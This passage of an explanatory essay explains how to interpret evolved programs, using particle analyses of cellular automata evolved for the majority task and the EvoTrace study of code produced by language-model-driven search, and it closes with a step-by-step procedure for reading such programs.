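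Each bit determines only what one cell does next in one situation. The strategy comes from many of these bits acting together over many steps. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading the table to explaining how a calculator finds square roots by studying the electrons in its chip.

### Finding the parts in the behaviour

They looked at what the rule did. If each step is printed as a row of black squares for 1s and white squares for 0s, with later steps further down the page, most of the picture is solid black, solid white and checkerboard regions. These regions continue their pattern, so once a reader has recognised them, the reader can learn little more from them about how the ring reaches a decision.

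The researchers therefore filtered them out. A small program scans each row, blanks every cell that fits one of the three patterns, and marks the places where one pattern gives way to another. What remains is a set of lines, the moving boundaries between regions, which the researchers call *particles*. This rule has six kinds:

| Region on the left | Region on the right | What the boundary does |
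|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Stays still |
| White | Black | Splits at once, with a checkerboard opening in the gap |
| White | Checkerboard | Moves left, 1 cell per step |
| Checkerboard | Black | Moves right, 1 cell per step |
| Black | Checkerboard | Moves right, 3 cells per step |
| Checkerboard | White | Moves left, 3 cells per step |

Together with a list of what happens when two boundaries collide, this table is enough to follow a decision. Take a ring with one black block of 85 cells and one white block of 64, and ignore the width of the boundaries:

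1. Where white meets black, a checkerboard opens and grows by one cell per step in each direction. Its left edge moves through the white block and its right edge through the black one.
2. Both edges are heading for the still boundary on the far side of the ring. The white block is shorter, so the left edge gets there first, after 64 steps, and the white block is gone.
3. That collision creates a fast boundary, with black on its left and checkerboard on its right. It moves right at 3 cells per step, behind the checkerboard's other edge, which moves at 1.
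4. The checkerboard is now 128 cells wide and shrinks by 2 cells per step. After another 64 steps it has disappeared, and the whole ring is black.

The rule compares the lengths of the two blocks by racing across them, which takes twice as many steps as the shorter block has cells. By symmetry, white wins if the black block is shorter.

A random starting row contains many blocks, so many such races run at once. Some end in a draw, where two fast boundaries meet and leave a still boundary. Its distance from where the checkerboard first opened is twice the difference in length between the two blocks, so its position records the result of that race for use in a larger one.

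The program has parts with separate roles and limited interaction, but they exist only while it runs, and no group of bits in the table corresponds to any one boundary.

The regular regions in this rule are easy to see, but they can be harder to see in others. *Automated Pattern Detection* discusses an automaton whose output looks random, although in most places every second cell is 0 and only the cells in between vary. Filtering out this pattern reveals boundaries that wander at random and annihilate each other when they meet. The paper gives an algorithm for building such filters. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) reports that the same kind of analysis worked on rules evolved for a second task, in which all the cells must come to blink in unison.

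### Predicting performance and mistakes

A description in terms of moving boundaries might be appealing but wrong, so it needs testing. One test is whether it explains why some rules do worse than others. Another run produced a rule with a similar strategy that uses stripes instead of a checkerboard. The stripes cut into black at one cell per step but into white at only half a cell per step. On the ring with 85 black cells and 64 white ones, the rule therefore eliminates the black block first and gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy on 149 cells is 76.6%, close to the better rule's, but falls to 64.1% on 999 cells.

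The description also divides the better rule's mistakes into two types. Some happen in the first few steps, before clear regions have formed. In one example, 48% of the cells started as 1s, but after eight steps the black regions covered 65 cells and the white ones 44. The larger colour then won the races, as it should, but the answer was wrong because 1s had started in the minority. Other mistakes happen later, when the regions have the right totals but small islands of the winning colour get cut off inside the other. These become more frequent as the ring gets longer, which accounts for the fall from 77.5% to 72.8%.

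Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested the description more strictly by building a model that contains boundaries and no cells:

1. Run the real rule on 10,000 random rows until only regular regions and boundaries remain, which takes about 12 steps on average for the best rule. Record how often each kind of boundary occurs.
2. Place boundaries round an imaginary ring at random, with those frequencies.
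3. Calculate from their speeds which two will collide first, and replace them with the result of that collision.
4. Repeat until no boundaries are left or time runs out, and note which colour fills the ring.

In the model, boundaries have no width, collisions take no time, and only two boundaries can collide at once. When a collision can have more than one result, the model picks one at random, with probabilities measured from the real rule. Despite these simplifications, the model's success rate was generally very close to the real rule's for five rules from one run on the majority task and five from a run on the blinking task.

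This is strong evidence that the boundaries carry out the computation once they appear. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, which the model skips and where the first type of mistake arises. The model also needs starting frequencies measured by running the rule, so it cannot predict performance from the 128 bits alone.

### What the ancestors showed

The same description also made sense of how the rule evolved. Crutchfield and colleagues traced its ancestors and compared their behaviour on identical starting rows:

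| Generation | Score in the search | Accuracy on the harder test | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 50.0% | Turns everything to 1 |
| 8 | 61% | 50.0% | Makes an exception for some rows with very few 1s |
| 13 | 82% | 51.3% | Spreads large blocks of 0s |
| 17 | 92% | 59.5% | Often compares the sizes of regions |
| 18 | 98% | 69.1% | The boundary between black and white stops drifting |
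| 33 | 97% | 73.5% | No longer spreads blocks |

The final rule appeared in generation 64. By generation 13, the search had reached most of its final score, but the rule was still barely better than guessing on the harder test.

The checkerboard was already present in generation 8 but did nothing useful. Two entries in the table sustain it, and flipping either or both left the score at 61% and the accuracy at 50%. By generation 17, the same change lowered the score from 92% to 86% and the accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. The checkerboard had become useful because block spreading, an older strategy, had mostly stopped overriding it. Block spreading overrides the checkerboard wherever both occur, which happened in 86% of sampled rows with a majority of 1s in generation 13 but only 12% in generation 17. Finding the generation in which a feature first appears therefore doesn't show when it became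 useful.

### Names and comments written by a language model

LLM-driven search produces ordinary source code, with functions, descriptive names and comments. EvoTrace, a dataset collected by Pelleriti and colleagues (May 2026), helps to test whether anyone who can program can understand such code. It contains 121 runs of four search systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), each with 100 iterations. Five language models made the changes. Six of the tasks are mathematical problems in Python, and ten are programming-competition problems in C++.

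One of their examples shows what a comment is worth. The task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program uses simulated annealing, which accepts many bad moves at first and fewer as a number called the temperature falls. One edit changed these settings:

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 35 | 25 |
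| Steps per restart | 250,000 | 280,000 |
| Starting temperature | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cooling rate | 0.99992 | 0.99993 |

In the old comment, the model wrote that it had increased the number of restarts "to escape local minima". In the new one, it described the lower number as "balanced". Both comments sound reasonable, but the model wrote each one before the program was scored, so they record predictions rather than results. They also describe changes from earlier versions, which a reader of the final program will not see.

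The old and new settings differ less than they appear to. If the program multiplies the temperature by the cooling rate at every step, as such programs usually do, the temperature falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the old settings and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the new ones. The total number of steps drops by 20%, from 8.75 million to 7 million. The score rose by 0.067, but the same edit also deleted a final phase of the search, and a reader can't tell from the comments or the score which change helped.

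A language model supplies names and can divide a program into separate parts, but its comments are an unreliable guide to what the code is meant to do. EvoTrace didn't measure readability directly, because it didn't ask people to read the programs and answer questions about them, but each finding affects what a reader has to do.

**Size.** In the mathematics runs, the best program at the end had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. This growth is mild compared with bloat in classic genetic programming, and it isn't bloat if the added lines raised the score. The constants make reading harder than the extra lines do, because a reader can't tell from a bare 0.99993 whether 0.9 would work as well, or from the number of constants how many of them matter. The competition programs stayed about the same size, but they aren't necessarily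 easy to read, because those runs began with large programs.

**Repeated lines.** In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five iterations before. The paper's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to its appendix the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats must be lower. The overall share rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs, which is partly expected because the stock of deleted lines can only grow.

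This finding is about the search, and the final program may contain no trace of the repetition. It matters when reading the edit history, because much of that history consists of changes that later edits undid. It also means that a line's presence in the final program is weak evidence that the search tested the alternatives before keeping it.

**Tuned constants.** Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only their constants. For each program, a language model chose up to eight constants, and a standard tuning method tried 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the programs. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the best program from the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, the run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

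This suggests that an earlier program may contain all the structure that matters, and that later edits may have been a slow way of adjusting numbers. But the paper doesn't explain how the 15 were chosen from the 36, and it compares a tuned earlier program with an untuned final one, which might also have improved with tuning. The result also doesn't show that the evolved structure was unimportant, because the search produced the intermediate programs too.

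**Overfitting.** By the counts in the paper's own table, three of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the competition problems on which they were re-scored, not two as the previous section said. EvoX overfitted on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9, ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6 and GEPA on 1 of 7. The size of the loss varies widely. EvoX's three cases lost 1, 3 and 45 rating points on the private tests, while the worst cases for ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve lost 1,610 and 1,995.

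These programs had the same familiar structure as the ones that generalised, so a familiar structure doesn't rule out condition dependence. A careful reader might still have noticed the problem, but nobody tried to find it by reading the programs.

The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was short, with a median of six edits in mathematics and four in the competition problems, so reading every edit is practical. Most of the recorded programs are on branches that did not lead to the best program, so the reader can ignore them.

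The other result concerns how much of a program needs explaining. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and, for each one, sent the original prompt to a model ten times. The replies almost always ran and hardly ever reproduced the original code, but they reached a median of 76% of its score. Much of the gain came from something that many different programs could share, so a reader who tries to justify every detail of the one that happened to be saved will be looking for reasons behind details that arose by chance.

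### A procedure for reading an evolved program

The following procedure applies to a circuit, a table of bits or a Python file, provided the reader has removed the unused code and kept the records of the search.

**1. Stating the question.** Specific questions, such as "Why does it fail on larger inputs?" or "Can it run for a year without a fault?", have a natural stopping point that "How does it work?" lacks. They may also need quite different amounts of detail. For example, Thompson and Layzell could argue that their circuit was unlikely to misbehave after long use without knowing how it stored the length of a pulse.

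**2. A reader can find the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared** by running the saved ancestors, oldest first, on a few inputs that show the behaviour. The reader can then compare that ancestor with its parent, and the difference is usually much smaller than the final program. In the majority task, the ancestors from generations 13 and 17 show the change from spreading blocks to comparing regions, before later generations refined it. Disabling the new feature in each later ancestor also shows when the score starts to depend on it.

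The type of edit can help with the search. In EvoTrace, edits that replaced a core algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score compared with other edits, and edits that made the same calculation faster had 1.61 times. The most common type only adjusted constants. (Edits that added or removed an outside library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but a language model did the labelling, and that was the one category where it agreed poorly with a human check.)

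**3. A reader can separate the structure from the tuned constants.** It helps to think of a program as p = s(θ), where s is the structure and θ is the list of adjustable numbers. The reader can move those numbers to a block at the top of the file and name each one. The block excludes numbers that belong to the problem, such as the count of points to place, and mathematical constants such as π.

The next step is to change each number, first by 10% and then by a factor of two or more, and score the program several times. If the score hardly changes, the exact value needs no explanation. If several numbers matter only in combination, it helps to name the combination. In the annealing program, the final temperature and the total number of steps are more informative than the four settings.

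When one edit changed both structure and constants, a reader can make two new versions, each with only one of the changes. For the annealing edit, one version would have the old settings without the final phase, and the other would have the new settings with it.

**4. Form an explanation.** The explanation doesn't have to be in terms of lines of code. Recording what happens inside the program on a few inputs may reveal better units, as the picture of black and white squares did. The abnormal inputs that Thompson and Layzell used on the tone discriminator serve the same purpose. Comments or a language model's description of the code can also suggest an explanation, but at this stage it is a guess.

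An explanation should be specific enough that it could be proved wrong. "If the ring has two blocks, the longer one fills it in twice as many steps as the shorter one has cells" can be checked by counting the steps, whereas "The rule combines local information to reach a global decision" fits every outcome.

**5. Predict what the program will do on new inputs.** Write the predictions down before running the program, and choose inputs for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether a majority rule compares regions or spreads blocks of eight or more 0s. Both explanations predict the same result on most random rows with a clear majority. They differ on a ring of 139 1s and ten consecutive 0s, which will turn to all 0s if the rule spreads blocks, but to all 1s after about 20 steps if it compares regions as described above.

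One correct prediction could be luck. If a wrong explanation gives the right prediction half the time, it will be right ten times in a row in only about one of a thousand attempts. Numbers, such as the 20 steps, and particular mistakes are harder to predict by accident. For the rule with the stripes, for example, a reader should be able to predict that the ring with 85 black cells and 64 white ones will mistakenly turn white.
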